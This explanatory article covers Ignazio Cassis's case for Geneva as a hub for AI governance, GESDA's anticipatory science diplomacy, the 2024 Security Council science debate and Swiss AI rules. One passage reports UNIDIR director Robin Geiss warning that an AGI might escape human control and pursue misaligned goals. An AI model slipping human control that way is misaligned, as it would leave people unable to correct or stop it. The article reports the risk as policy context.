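# Ignazio Cassis on Geneva as a hub for AI governance and science diplomacy

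## Cassis and his case for Geneva

Ignazio Cassis is a Swiss physician and politician who has headed the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) since November 2017. As foreign minister, he has argued that states, scientists and companies should work out the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies in Geneva, where the United Nations has its European headquarters. Swiss documents on the subject repeatedly refer to AI governance, which means the laws, treaties, technical standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. They also repeatedly refer to science diplomacy, which means bringing scientific evidence into negotiations between states and using scientific cooperation to keep states in contact when ordinary diplomacy stalls.

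Cassis comes from Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton, where he worked as chief medical officer. In 2007 he entered the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, for the centre-right Liberals (FDP). Parliament elected him to the government in 2017. He was President of the Confederation in 2022 and will probably hold the post again in 2027. In 2026 he chairs the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security forum of 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America.

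The Swiss presidency carries less power than the title suggests. Switzerland has no prime minister. Its government, the Federal Council, consists of seven ministers of equal rank, called Federal Councillors, who decide together and each run a department. One of them chairs the government for a year as President while still running a department. The glossary of the Federal Council's *Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021-24* (2020) assigns foreign policy to "the entire Federal Council" and its coordination to the FDFA. Several departments share responsibility for AI. Albert Rösti's Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC) leads on the AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027. Guy Parmelin, President in 2026, runs economic affairs, education and research. So Cassis can speak for Geneva, but he cannot commit Swiss money or set Swiss AI policy on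 his own.

### What Geneva contains

The Swiss use the name International Geneva for the UN bodies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in and around the city. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, counted 43 international organisations, missions from about 183 UN member states and several hundred NGOs there in *The Federal Council is investing a quarter of a billion Swiss francs* (2025).

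Several of these organisations already deal with AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, sets technical standards. It also runs AI for Good, a summit on using AI for development, with Switzerland as co-host. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission write voluntary standards for industry. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, adopted its first resolution on AI systems in October 2026 and warned of the threats they pose, as Swissinfo reported in *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI* (2026). Diplomats also come to Geneva for disarmament talks, including those on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

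In July 2026, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Four days after it opened, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains diplomats and officers, helped present a study on safeguards against catastrophic AI risks, according to GCSP's *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* (2026).

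Geneva hosts a lot of this activity, but little of it is binding. Companies may ignore an industrial standard unless a law or a customer requires it, and a Human Rights Council resolution has no legal force. Geneva does have many skilled negotiators, and governments are used to sending them there.

### The digital strategy of 2020

The plan to turn this cluster into a centre for digital rules goes back to September 2017, when National Council member Claude Béglé submitted a request for the government to examine how Switzerland could become the "global epicentre" of governance in cyberspace. He also suggested a kind of Geneva Convention for digitalisation, with a neutral organisation in the city to carry it out. The Federal Council accepted the request but thought the convention "almost impossible to implement". The National Council passed the request by 113 votes to 78 in March 2018.

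Cassis took up the hub idea without the convention. Presenting the general foreign policy strategy for 2020–23, he spoke, as Swissinfo reported, of positioning Geneva as a hub for collective action at a global level. The Federal Council then adopted the Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–24 on 4 November 2020, with a foreword by Cassis. It has four fields of action:

- digital governance, meaning international rules and the institutions that look after them;
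- prosperity and sustainable development, which takes in data flows, digital trade and technology for aid work;
- cybersecurity, with an emphasis on how existing international law applies to attacks through computer networks;
- digital self-determination, the idea that people should be able to see, use and control data about themselves.

The document deals much more with data and network security than with AI, which it discusses mainly in one paragraph under digital self-determination. There the Swiss Federal Council listed the risks as opaque decisions, discriminatory decisions and the absence of a human with final responsibility, and promised to support "moderate regulation". This was a reasonable summary for 2020.

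The government was more ambitious about Geneva. It wanted to attract the "institutional pillars" of any future system of digital governance to the city and to strengthen bodies already there, such as the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, and the Geneva Internet Platform, which trains and informs diplomats. Its ideas for the future included an international AI centre and the UN's planned technology envoy. In *Coherent foreign policy in the digital space*, the FDFA went further and stated outright that "International Geneva will be the hub for digital governance."

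The case for Geneva rested on the view that AI governance was fragmented. By 2020 the UN had counted about 160 sets of ethical AI principles around the world. Governments were discussing the same problems in separate forums, or "thematic silos", and could pick whichever forum suited them. The Federal Council hoped to fix this by bringing together people from the separate forums, most of whom already had offices in Geneva. It did not expect a single treaty to solve the problem.

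In 2021 the FDFA set up a Digitalisation Division, described in its *Strategic framework*, to carry out the strategy. The strategy ran out at the end of 2024, apparently without a stand-alone successor. Its aim for Geneva reappeared in June 2025 in the government's host state dispatch for 2026–29, a request to parliament for money and powers to look after international organisations. The dispatch lists the governance of new technologies among its priorities. As far as Geneva is concerned, digital rules have gone from having their own policy to being one of several reasons for keeping international organisations in the city.

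### The argument in the speeches

Cassis gave the fullest version of his case on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Geneva Day* (2026), he asked whether states were succeeding at jointly managing problems that none can solve alone, and answered that one "can only be partially optimistic". He said that arms spending was rising while conflict prevention was declining, and that International Geneva had to adapt. Across this and his other speeches, he argues that technology moves faster than politics, that no state can manage it alone, and that Geneva is unusually well equipped to help.

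Cassis made the claim about speed most clearly in his October 2025 address to the yearly summit of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that forecasts scientific advances for diplomats. New fields are opening "faster than politics can follow", he said in *Geopolitics of knowledge* (2025), citing quantum computing, neurotechnologies and synthetic biology. He did not name AI, although the claim fits it at least as well. The claim is hard to dispute, but it supports his case for Geneva less than it seems to, because a forum in which nearly two hundred governments seek agreement may well be slower than a single parliament or regulator. Cassis's answer is that diplomats should start talks before a technology arrives, so that slow talks have time to finish.

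Multilateralism is founded on the idea that no state can manage alone, and there is an obvious case for applying it to AI, since models and the harm they do cross borders easily. The Swiss Federal Council had gone further in 2020, concluding that even states acting together could not secure the digital space without private companies. In May 2026, Cassis opened an OSCE conference at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the text published by the FDFA, he told delegates that AI, quantum computing and neurotechnology "are not neutral developments" but "strategic assets" that increasingly define sovereignty. If he is right, though, the countries ahead in AI have a strong motive to keep their advantage out of any negotiation, and they become more reluctant to accept common rules as the need for those rules grows.

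"Few places in the world", Cassis said in Davos, combine "historical legitimacy, technical expertise, stability, operational capacity, and openness" as Geneva does. The legitimacy comes from a long record of hosting talks, and the expertise from the organisations described above. Openness is the most vulnerable of these qualities because it depends on other governments regarding Switzerland as neutral. Russia has said that it stopped doing so after Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions in 2022, the year of Cassis's presidency. The list also omits proximity to the companies that build the most capable systems, which matters a good deal for AI. Those companies are mostly in the United States and China.

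Cassis moves between a modest and an ambitious case for Geneva. The modest case is that Geneva is "a place that keeps dialogue possible — even when dialogue seems impossible". This seems sound to methodical sceptics and supporters alike, because a meeting place can be useful even if the strongest powers concede nothing there. The ambitious case, which needs results to back it up, is that Geneva is a "laboratory" that tests new forms of cooperation, and a place where states negotiate norms and sometimes redefine them.

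In Davos Cassis tied all this to the Host State Strategy 2026–2029, which he said parliament had approved the month before. Its four pillars are:

- openness and facilitation, meaning a neutral and predictable setting for talks;
- infrastructure, meaning buildings, security and digital systems for the tens of thousands of people who work in International Geneva;
- partnerships with the canton, the city, private companies and philanthropists;
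- governance of new technologies.

His only sentence on the last of these was about closer links between science and diplomacy in fields "from global health to AI and digital governance". The speech doesn't mention AI anywhere else.

### How much Cassis says about AI

Cassis (2026) said more about AI in his OSCE address, *OSCE Conference ‘Anticipating technologies’*. He opened with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and its "machine that thinks — and decides", and later said that technology is no longer only a tool but "is becoming an actor". He also warned that "Technology won't wait for us", a line quoted in Vindobona's *Between Quantum Physics and Diplomacy*. In these remarks about power and urgency, he treats AI as one of several disruptive technologies and does not discuss the details of AI policy, such as which systems need testing or what developers should have to disclose.

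At the UN General Assembly, Cassis has spoken about other subjects. His address of 22 September 2025, *80th UN General Assembly* (Cassis, 2025), was about protecting humanitarian workers. The FDFA's *Ignazio Cassis reaffirms Switzerland's foreign policy priorities at 80th UN General Assembly* (2025) listed the priorities as peace, humanitarian law and multilateral cooperation. Karin Keller-Sutter, President that year, stressed Geneva's role as the UN's operational centre, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance. In September 2026 the national address again fell to the President, by then Parmelin. The Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss participation at opening of UN General Assembly in New York* (2026) announced a programme for Cassis consisting of current geopolitical questions and his work for the OSCE.

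Other members of the government have made the case for Geneva in terms of AI. Parmelin's speech at AI for Good in July 2025, read out by a senior FDFA official and published by Digital Watch as *Welcome address* (2025), was entirely about AI. He wanted Geneva to be a "technology deployment hub" for developing and launching practical tools, as well as a place for setting norms. A year later Rösti spoke on behalf of some forty countries at the Global Dialogue, and two days afterwards he opened AI for Good (Rösti, 2026, in *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*). When GESDA met in October 2026, its director said AI would be everywhere on the agenda. La Télé's *L’IA et les records de vitesse de la science* (2026) quotes the foundation's leaders, not Cassis. His distinctive theme is the link between science and diplomacy, and he uses AI as an example of it.

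### The money

On 20 June 2025 the Federal Council announced CHF 269 million for International Geneva, and Cassis presented the package to the press. The exact figure is CHF 269.1 million, according to the FDFA's *The Federal Council is strengthening International Geneva's position* (2025). The main parts are these:

| Part of the package | CHF million | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary credit for 2025 | 21.5 | Spending on urgent measures |
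| Host state credit for 2026–29 | 130.4 | Spending, of which 21.5 continues the urgent measures in 2026 |
| Suspended loan repayments, 2025 and 2026 | up to 38.7 | Relief for some organisations that owe money on their buildings |
| Loan to the Building Foundation for International Organisations | 78 | Interest-free, over 50 years, to renovate a third of the foundation's properties |

About CHF 152 million, a little over half of the headline sum, is spending. The rest is a loan and a pause in repayments. The spending comes to roughly CHF 30 million a year from 2025 to 2029, compared with the roughly CHF 500 million a year that the FDFA alone had been spending on International Geneva. The Swiss Federal Council estimated that International Geneva contributes CHF 4 billion to the country's economic output, which makes the package look as much like sensible business as idealism. The Council did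 not publish a separate amount for the governance of new technologies.

The Canton of Geneva and the Wilsdorf Foundation, a private charity, also endowed a new foundation with CHF 50 million over five years. The canton set aside another CHF 10 million for NGOs, and the city gave CHF 2 million.

The National Council approved the federal measures on 15 September 2025, and Cassis's remark in Davos indicates that the parliamentary process ended in December. The FDFA noted in *Federal measures for International Geneva* (2026) that the government was cutting back elsewhere at the time, which is fair evidence that the commitment is real.

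### Cuts, rivals and silos

Switzerland introduced the package because several UN member states had cut or suspended their contributions, and organisations in Geneva were cutting budgets and staff or considering moving abroad. If they leave, Geneva will lose the expertise and operational capacity that Cassis cites in his argument. Nicolas Bideau, the FDFA's head of communication, called the Swiss money "commensurate with the challenges" in a newsletter from the FDFA (2025). That description is generous, since the urgent measures of CHF 21.5 million a year come to half a million francs for each of the 43 organisations if divided equally. This amount can help an office through a temporary shortfall but cannot replace a large donor. The FDFA itself makes the more defensible claim that the measures are a way to gain time for long-term decisions. It also supports UN reform but argues that short-term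 savings alone will not achieve it. In September 2026 the government still called the UN's finances a cause for concern.

Competition from other host cities is partly about rent and office space, and Switzerland has responded with renovated buildings, easier loans and better digital systems. For AI, cities also compete to host the important meetings, and Geneva's record there is mixed. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted AI summits between governments before Switzerland's turn came. The two agreements that Parmelin praised in his 2025 speech, the Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN's Global Digital Compact, came from institutions in Strasbourg and New York. The UN also based its technology envoy in New York, and the Global Dialogue is due to move there for its second meeting in 2027. Geneva is clearly one of the places where governments discuss AI, but the evidence doesn't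 support calling it "the hub", as the FDFA did in 2020.

Foraus, a Swiss foreign policy think tank that wants Geneva to succeed, makes a different kind of criticism. Its *Break the silos, Bridge the gap* argues that UN agencies in the city work in isolation from one another and from the officials who enforce technology laws. It cites the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, where at least one side event in 2025 discussed the effect of online platforms on teenagers' mental health. Yet most of the assembly's attendees are health specialists with little or no power over platforms, and the regulators who have that power were mostly absent.

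The remedy foraus proposes is deliberately narrow. Under its proposal, Switzerland would look for problems on which the major powers are already inclined to agree, such as protecting minors online, where an American court ruling and a European investigation had recently pointed in a similar direction. It would then bring enforcement officials to Geneva, not only their international relations staff, to compare methods with the UN's experts, starting with the 2027 summit. This would avoid the problem with strategic assets, because countries can compare methods of checking age without giving up a technological lead, but it would do little about the most powerful AI systems.

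The Swiss government had made the same point about silos in its own strategy five years earlier, and had proposed closer networking among the Geneva organisations. In July 2026 Rösti went further, saying that Switzerland wanted the summit to connect norm-making with science, technology and practical use, and that AI governance had to be operational. This is close to what foraus asked for, though he did not list regulators. The think tank also called on Switzerland to adopt its own technology rules, above all for online platforms. The Federal Council had postponed its draft in April 2025, and foraus suggested this was most likely for fear of antagonising the United States during trade talks. The Council opened a public consultation on a platform law that October.

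## GESDA and the Security Council debate of 2024

GESDA exists to put into practice Cassis's idea of starting talks before a technology arrives. The Federal Council and the Canton of Geneva founded it in 2019, with support from the City of Geneva. It is an independent foundation funded by public and private money. Swiss officials call its method anticipatory science diplomacy.

Cassis has given several reasons for setting up GESDA. In *Ignazio Cassis*, a Geneva Solutions interview from about the end of 2020, he said the aim was to prepare society for change, not to predict the future. He was blunter in a video message to the first GESDA summit in October 2021, saying that more and more people expected a "new Cold War" over science and technology, AP reported. He wanted GESDA to be an "honest broker" that would help poor countries as well as rich ones benefit from research.

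A year later, as President of the Confederation, Cassis told the second summit that GESDA was a tool for states and did not replace them. It would find as much common ground as possible and then hand the matter over. "Once the challenge is there, the opportunity is gone," he said, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland's president touts value of anticipatory science diplomacy* (2022).

The idea is plausible, since governments have less to lose by agreeing on rules for a technology before anyone makes money or wins battles with it. But they also have less reason to pay attention at that stage, and the forecast may be wrong. AI is an awkward case for GESDA because companies were already selling it widely when the first summit met, so by Cassis's reasoning, much of the opportunity to act early had passed before GESDA was properly running.

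### From forecast to institution

GESDA's work starts with the Science Breakthrough Radar, a survey of what scientists expect in their fields over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. More than 500 scientists contributed to the first edition, which GESDA published in autumn 2021. The Radar now draws on more than 2,400 scientists from over 90 countries and covers 42 topics, according to GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit*.

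Diplomats, officials, executives, philanthropists and researchers then discuss the findings, mainly at a summit in Geneva every October. More than 900 people attended the first summit. The fifth, in 2025, had more than 1,000 participants and 90 speakers, according to GESDA's *5th Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit concludes three days*. If a proposal attracts enough partners, GESDA helps turn it into a project or a new institution.

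After a three-year pilot phase, the Federal Council extended GESDA's mandate to 2032 and promised CHF 3 million a year for ten years from 2023, just under a third of the foundation's basic costs. In *Science diplomacy* (2022), the Federal Council called the pilot a success, although GESDA had held its first summit only five months earlier. It cited the number of scientists involved, the attendance and the greater visibility of International Geneva. These are measures of activity and give little indication of whether diplomats had done anything differently as a result.

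Quantum computing is GESDA's most developed example. A quantum computer exploits the behaviour of matter at very small scales. A large enough one would far outperform any ordinary computer on some problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking common forms of encryption. Few countries can afford to build such machines, so there is a risk that only a few will benefit.

The project didn't quite follow the sequence of forecast, discussion and action. GESDA and XPRIZE, an organisation that runs prize competitions, announced a quantum computing prize about a week before the first summit. At the second summit, in October 2022, GESDA announced the Open Quantum Institute, which opened in 2023 to give all countries access to quantum computing and find uses for it that serve the common good. The FDFA, GESDA, CERN and the Swiss bank UBS work together on the institute, according to the Swiss government's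 *The geopolitics of knowledge* (2025). CERN hosts it and UBS supports it.

The institute collects "use cases", problems in areas such as health or food that a quantum computer might help solve, and works out how to test them. The two most advanced had reached the testing stage by the time of GESDA's *Quantum for All Progress Report 2024* (2025). GESDA's list of countries supplying experts includes the United States, India, Brazil and South Africa, but not China or Russia, which is a weakness in a project meant to head off a new Cold War. The prize competition, which Google's quantum division also backs, had reached 20 semi-finalists by October 2025.

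In 2024 GESDA also invited all the permanent missions in Geneva to a symposium, where participants discussed how quantum computers could break current encryption and how political rivalry could lead to competing technical standards. According to GESDA's *The Quantum Diplomacy Symposium*, their views would feed into a report on governance that October. A year later, the Open Quantum Institute and GESDA published another report, *Intelligence Report on Quantum Diplomacy in Action 2025-2026* (2025). Work on quantum computing has thus gone from a forecast to a working institute in about two years. But the institute's practical work is about access to the technology, and states have yet to agree on rules for it.

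Two newer projects are less advanced. GESDA launched the Anticipation Gateway Initiative in October 2024 to give more people access to knowledge about coming science and technology. It includes a public exhibition, which has travelled to Osaka and Hong Kong, and a training curriculum for leaders.

The other project, from October 2025, is about brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain and use them to control machines. Cassis told the summit that GESDA was launching "a coalition of foundations and global partners". At the end of the summit, GESDA said it was starting to gather that coalition and was in talks with possible members, including the WHO Foundation, the Qatar Foundation, the OECD and the Swiss technical university EPFL. Patrick Aebischer, GESDA's vice chairman, said GESDA would begin working more formally on an ethical framework.

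Some of GESDA's early ideas were much larger. In 2021 it talked of helping to set up a global court for scientific disputes, and of a carbon removal effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Neither was among the results Cassis listed in his speeches of 2024 and 2025.

Cassis used part of his speech at the 2025 summit to defend science. He said the world was entering "a new geopolitics of knowledge", in which national interests trap scientific cooperation while people question, manipulate or deny scientific findings. He asked his audience to make science "a bridge between nations — not another line of division". He also announced a meeting on quantum computing that December, to follow up a discussion that Switzerland had led in the UN Security Council in 2024.

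GESDA scheduled its next summit for 14 to 16 October 2026 at Palexpo, Geneva's main exhibition centre. The programme had five themes: people, machines, life, planet and society. The "machines" theme covered AI, quantum technology and robotics, and included the question "what rules can the world still agree on?"

### Bringing science to the Security Council

Switzerland held an elected seat on the UN Security Council in 2023 and 2024 and chaired the Council in October 2024. Cassis used the presidency to hold a meeting on how scientific developments might affect peace and security.

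Swiss diplomats spent several months preparing for the debate. In May 2024 they organised an informal meeting on science for peace and security. In August, Council members visited Geneva and heard from GESDA's experts about AI, quantum technology, synthetic biology and neurotechnology. The risks they discussed included bioweapons and "cognitive warfare", according to GESDA. Henrietta Fore, who sits on GESDA's board, also told Council members in *Unlocking the potential of Science for Peace and Security* that military uses of advanced AI could have radical effects within five years.

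The Council had discussed technology before. China held a meeting on emerging technologies in 2021, the United States one on technology and security in 2022, and Britain one on AI in July 2023. Switzerland's new idea was for the Council to agree on a text about scientific developments in general.

Four experts briefed the Council on 21 October 2024, all from institutions in Geneva or Lausanne. Jocelyne Bloch, a neurosurgeon, and Grégoire Courtine, a neuroscientist, described a "digital bridge" that lets some paralysed people walk. One implant records brain activity, AI decodes the movement the patient intends, and a second implant stimulates the spinal cord below the injury. Courtine said that patients could also steer a drone by thought, and warned that healthy people might one day use such devices for military purposes. He added that electromagnetic interference could interrupt the connection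 and hackers could steal the data. Amin Awad, who chairs the foundation council of DCAF, a Geneva centre for security sector governance, recalled that while waiting for a chemical attack in the 1991 Gulf War, he had a protective suit but nearby civilians did not.

Cassis then spoke as Swiss foreign minister and concentrated on soldiers, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9753rd meeting* (2024). He said neurotechnology would soon improve their precision, endurance and pain tolerance, and might let them control extra limbs or see in the dark. Combining it with AI would allow "ultra-fast decision-making". This raised the questions of who controls decisions in war and how to ensure that the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in armed conflict, still apply.

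Cassis wanted the Council to keep science on its agenda, rely on experts and on tools "such as GESDA", and consider how new technologies affect peace operations. He also recommended that the UN Secretary-General regularly inform the Council about scientific advances, either in an annual briefing or in existing reports. Recommending a foundation that his own government had co-founded was a bit self-serving, but regular reports would have been useful whoever supplied the science.

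Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave the most far-reaching warning about AI. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could understand, learn and apply knowledge across a wide range of contexts. He described current systems as limited to narrow applications, a description that soon became outdated. Geiss warned that people might lose the ability to constrain an AGI more intelligent than they are, and might fail to keep its goals in line with human values, which he called the problem of value alignment. He said many experts regard loss of control as a plausible risk that deserves serious attention because the threat is existential.

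Cassis did not take up either danger, and none of the fifteen members mentioned AGI. Both men worried about human control, but Cassis was concerned about a soldier or commander deciding too fast, and Geiss about an AI system that nobody can stop. They were closer on procedure. Geiss proposed that the Council hold regular "horizon-scanning" discussions of technologies still in development and receive briefings from UN scientific bodies.

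### Four positions in the chamber

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, came closest to Geiss's concern. He said that AI must stay under human control at all times and that states must prevent autonomous killing by machines. He supported the "gradual inclusion" of science and technology in the Council's work and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing them. He also criticized countries that restrict technology exports in the name of national security, plainly meaning the United States, and said that such divisions could do more harm to peace than the technology itself.

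The American representative, Dorothy Shea, put more weight on existing agreements. She pointed to a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which all 193 member states had joined in March 2024, and to the Global Digital Compact. She criticised authoritarian governments for using technology to censor and spy on their citizens, and Russia for voting against a draft Council resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit. She said the Council had to address existing risks as well as watch for new ones.

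Russia's Vassily Nebenzia objected to the project itself, saying that other UN bodies were already negotiating on digital security, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, so it would be premature for the Council to anticipate their results. He did not think the Council should discuss "a new generation of soldiers and more effective fighters", which had been the main subject of Cassis's speech. He also complained that CERN would soon stop cooperating with scientists linked to Russian institutions. CERN's member states had made that decision together, but it weakens the claim that science in Geneva is a bridge open to everyone.

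Algeria's Amar Bendjama focused mainly on access, asking for technology transfer, financial support and a real role for scientists from developing countries. He also wanted disarmament measures to cover new technologies, and called for stronger protection against interference in other states' affairs, citing the Pegasus spyware. Guyana said that most armed conflicts take place in countries that do not develop these tools, and that developers must not use the developing world to test the tools' lethal effects.

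Cassis had support from Britain, which wanted scientific analysis in the Council's reports and briefings, and from Mozambique, which asked for regular briefings on new advances. But a presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members, so any one of them could have a sentence removed by objecting to it.

### What remained of the Swiss draft

Switzerland circulated its first draft on 4 October. Members met once in person and then negotiated by email. They used a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless someone objects before a deadline, and members broke the silence three times. Security Council Report, which is independent of the Council, describes the changes to the draft in *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024).

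| Subject | Early Swiss drafts | Adopted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the Council | Annual briefing by the Secretary-General, and attention to science in reports on the Council's agenda | No request |
| UN operations | Secretary-General to consider scientific advances in conflict prevention, analysis and mission planning | No request |
| Law | International law, with humanitarian law and human rights law named | International law, with only the UN Charter named |
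| Ethics | Responsible and ethical use, guided by equity and solidarity | No mention |

One member had the paragraph on reporting and UN operations removed. The references to humanitarian law, human rights law and ethics were also removed at one member's request. Security Council Report does not identify the member in either case. Russia is an obvious candidate because of its speech, particularly as another change added a reference to work in the General Assembly, but this isn't proof. The negotiations were almost over when Cassis spoke, so he was probably asking publicly for an annual briefing that his diplomats had already failed to secure in the negotiations.

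The Council adopted the statement unanimously that afternoon, according to the United Nations' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024). The statement does not mention AI, quantum computing or neurotechnology. Its closest reference is a sentence saying that the convergence of several scientific fields may bring "an unprecedented acceleration in capabilities and breakthroughs in the current decade". It includes a passage on closing technological divides, which several members had wanted, but limits technology transfer to what is voluntary and "on mutually agreed terms".

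The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024) ends with a promise by members to take scientific advances into account "more systematically, where appropriate, and in line with its mandate". The statement does not set a date for further discussion or make anyone responsible for it. Any member can later decide that a discussion is not appropriate.

Swiss officials have described the result more generously. The FDFA's *Opportunities and risks of science for peace and security* (2024) reports a commitment to "anticipating and more systematically incorporating science" but omits the words "where appropriate". At a Council debate on AI in September 2025, the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations (2025) said that the Council had affirmed its determination to consider science more systematically in order to identify critical areas proactively.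 The FDFA's claim that the 2024 text was the Council's first presidential statement on the effects of scientific developments on peace and security is better supported. Getting fifteen divided governments to agree on the subject was a small achievement.

### The follow-up on quantum computing

A month after the debate, on 22 November 2024, UNIDIR and GESDA held a one-day expert conference in Geneva on quantum technology and international security. Geiss had announced it in his briefing. UNIDIR's *Quantum technologies and their implications for international peace and security* (2024) lists a physicist from Duke University and a specialist in responsible computing from IBM among the speakers.

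It is unclear whether the meeting that Cassis announced for December 2025 took place. Switzerland had left the Council at the end of 2024, so it would have needed a member to call a formal meeting for it. The clearest evidence of a quantum session comes from the quantum software company Algorithmiq. Its chief executive, Sabrina Maniscalco, addressed the Security Council during a session on the subject, according to the company's *What the Future of Quantum Technology Means for Global Security*.

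Maniscalco called 2025 "last year", which places the session in 2026, and mentioned being in New York. She spoke in the evening and used slides, so it was probably an informal gathering. She also praised the Open Quantum Institute, which she said GESDA had created. This may well have been the December meeting, held on a later date, but the company did not name the host.

In her speech, Maniscalco explained that hackers can steal encrypted messages now and read them once quantum computers are powerful enough. She advised governments to list the systems that depend on vulnerable encryption and replace the most sensitive first. Her advice is more practical than anything in the presidential statement, but governments can follow it without the Security Council's permission.

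Council members have kept discussing technology. *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, lists the AI debate of September 2025 and informal meetings on commercial spyware and on ransomware attacks against medical facilities. Members had held a high-level debate on cybersecurity in June 2024, before the Swiss statement, so it is hard to credit Switzerland with the trend.

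### Effects on actual rules

GESDA says its Radar has helped shape international decisions, such as a Human Rights Council resolution on neurotechnology. The council took up the subject early, and a report it published in August 2024 described military research into brain stimulation and recommended close monitoring with a view to specific international rules. GESDA may have helped get neurotechnology onto the agenda, but its claim would be stronger if diplomats who negotiated the resolution confirmed that the Radar had changed what they wrote. The resolution places no binding duty on states or companies.

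Security Council Report's account of the negotiations is better evidence because it comes from outside GESDA and the Swiss government, and it lets us compare what Switzerland wanted with what it got. In these negotiations, anticipation produced an agreed text but no new procedure. The outcome also counts against the theory that early talks are easier, because members disagreed about which UN body should discuss the military uses Cassis described and whether to mention humanitarian law, even though most of those uses were still years away.

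Quantum computing should be the best test, since GESDA has worked on it from the start and the most powerful machines are still to come. In May 2026, four and a half years after the first summit, GESDA and the Open Quantum Institute again brought governments, companies and researchers together in Geneva. Participants were still discussing where an agreement might start. Giaccomo Ugarelli of IE University in Spain proposed starting with the "minimum common denominator" on which everyone could agree, according to IE University's *Advancing global governance of quantum technologies*.

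## Swiss positions on AI rules and autonomous weapons

Switzerland failed to get the Security Council to adopt new procedures, but it takes part in several efforts to write rules for AI. These efforts differ considerably in legal force, and Cassis's department leads on only one of them.

| Rules | Legal force | Who leads in Bern | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI Convention | Binding treaty that leaves states wide discretion | Justice department, with DETEC and the FDFA | Switzerland has signed but not ratified |
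| Swiss law to carry out the convention | Binding | Justice department | Public consultation due in spring 2027 |
| Codes of conduct for industry | Voluntary | DETEC | First toolkit published in October 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | None | Rösti (DETEC) spoke at the first meeting | Second meeting due in May 2027 |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Undecided | FDFA | Experts have two years to write a text |

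### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its AI Convention in May 2024. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador and deputy director of the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), chaired the committee that wrote it. According to *Swiss AI Regulation Takes Shape*, a briefing by the Zurich law firm Wenger Vieli, 57 countries took part. They included the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. The treaty is probably the best evidence that Swiss diplomats can broker an agreement on AI, although the talks took place in Strasbourg and Schneider's office belongs to DETEC, not to Cassis's foreign ministry.

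In December 2019 the Federal Council asked the Directorate of International Law in Cassis's department, the FDFA, to study how international rules on AI come about. The resulting report, *Künstliche Intelligenz und internationales Regelwerk*, covers closer work with standards bodies and a mandate to negotiate a legally binding Council of Europe instrument on AI. The directorate still handles questions of international AI regulation, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery.

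States that ratify the convention must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In practice they have to:

- assess the risks of AI systems to these values, before and during use, and act on what they find;
- give people enough information to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and a way to complain;
- let people know, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine;
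- set up independent oversight and report regularly to the other parties.

The convention has no court or fines of its own. *Swiss AI regulation*, a note by another law firm, Homburger, points out that the convention doesn't ban any specific use of AI either. States only have to consider whether they need such bans.

Two compromises further limit the convention. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but for all other companies, each state may choose between applying the convention's rules and taking "other appropriate measures". The United States had wanted states to have even more freedom. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, as long as they respect international law, and it excludes national defence altogether. Campaign groups that followed the talks objected to both provisions, with some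 reason, since private companies build nearly all advanced AI systems and armies are among the most dangerous users. But a stricter text might well have lost American support, and a treaty without the United States would have covered even fewer of those companies.

Rösti signed the convention for Switzerland in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Switzerland doesn't have to carry out the treaty until it ratifies it, and parliament must first approve both the treaty and the changes to Swiss law.

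### Sector laws instead of an AI act

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council announced in *AI regulation* (2025) that it intended to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. To do so, Switzerland would change existing laws, sector by sector where possible, rather than write a general AI law like the European Union's AI Act. The EU law sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Violations can bring large fines. Under the Swiss approach, health law will cover medical AI, for example, and transport law will cover self-driving cars. General rules will cover only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

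The decision came a day after the American vice president warned Europeans against excessive regulation at the AI summit in Paris. Swissinfo described the Swiss choice as an apparent attempt to find a balance between the EU and the United States, and called it late compared with other advanced economies.

The Federal Council gave the administration until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft law for public consultation, but OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 28 October, gives spring 2027 as the new date. The draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Supervision may be the hardest of these to settle. According to Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*, the government will consider state supervision and industry self-regulation under government oversight.

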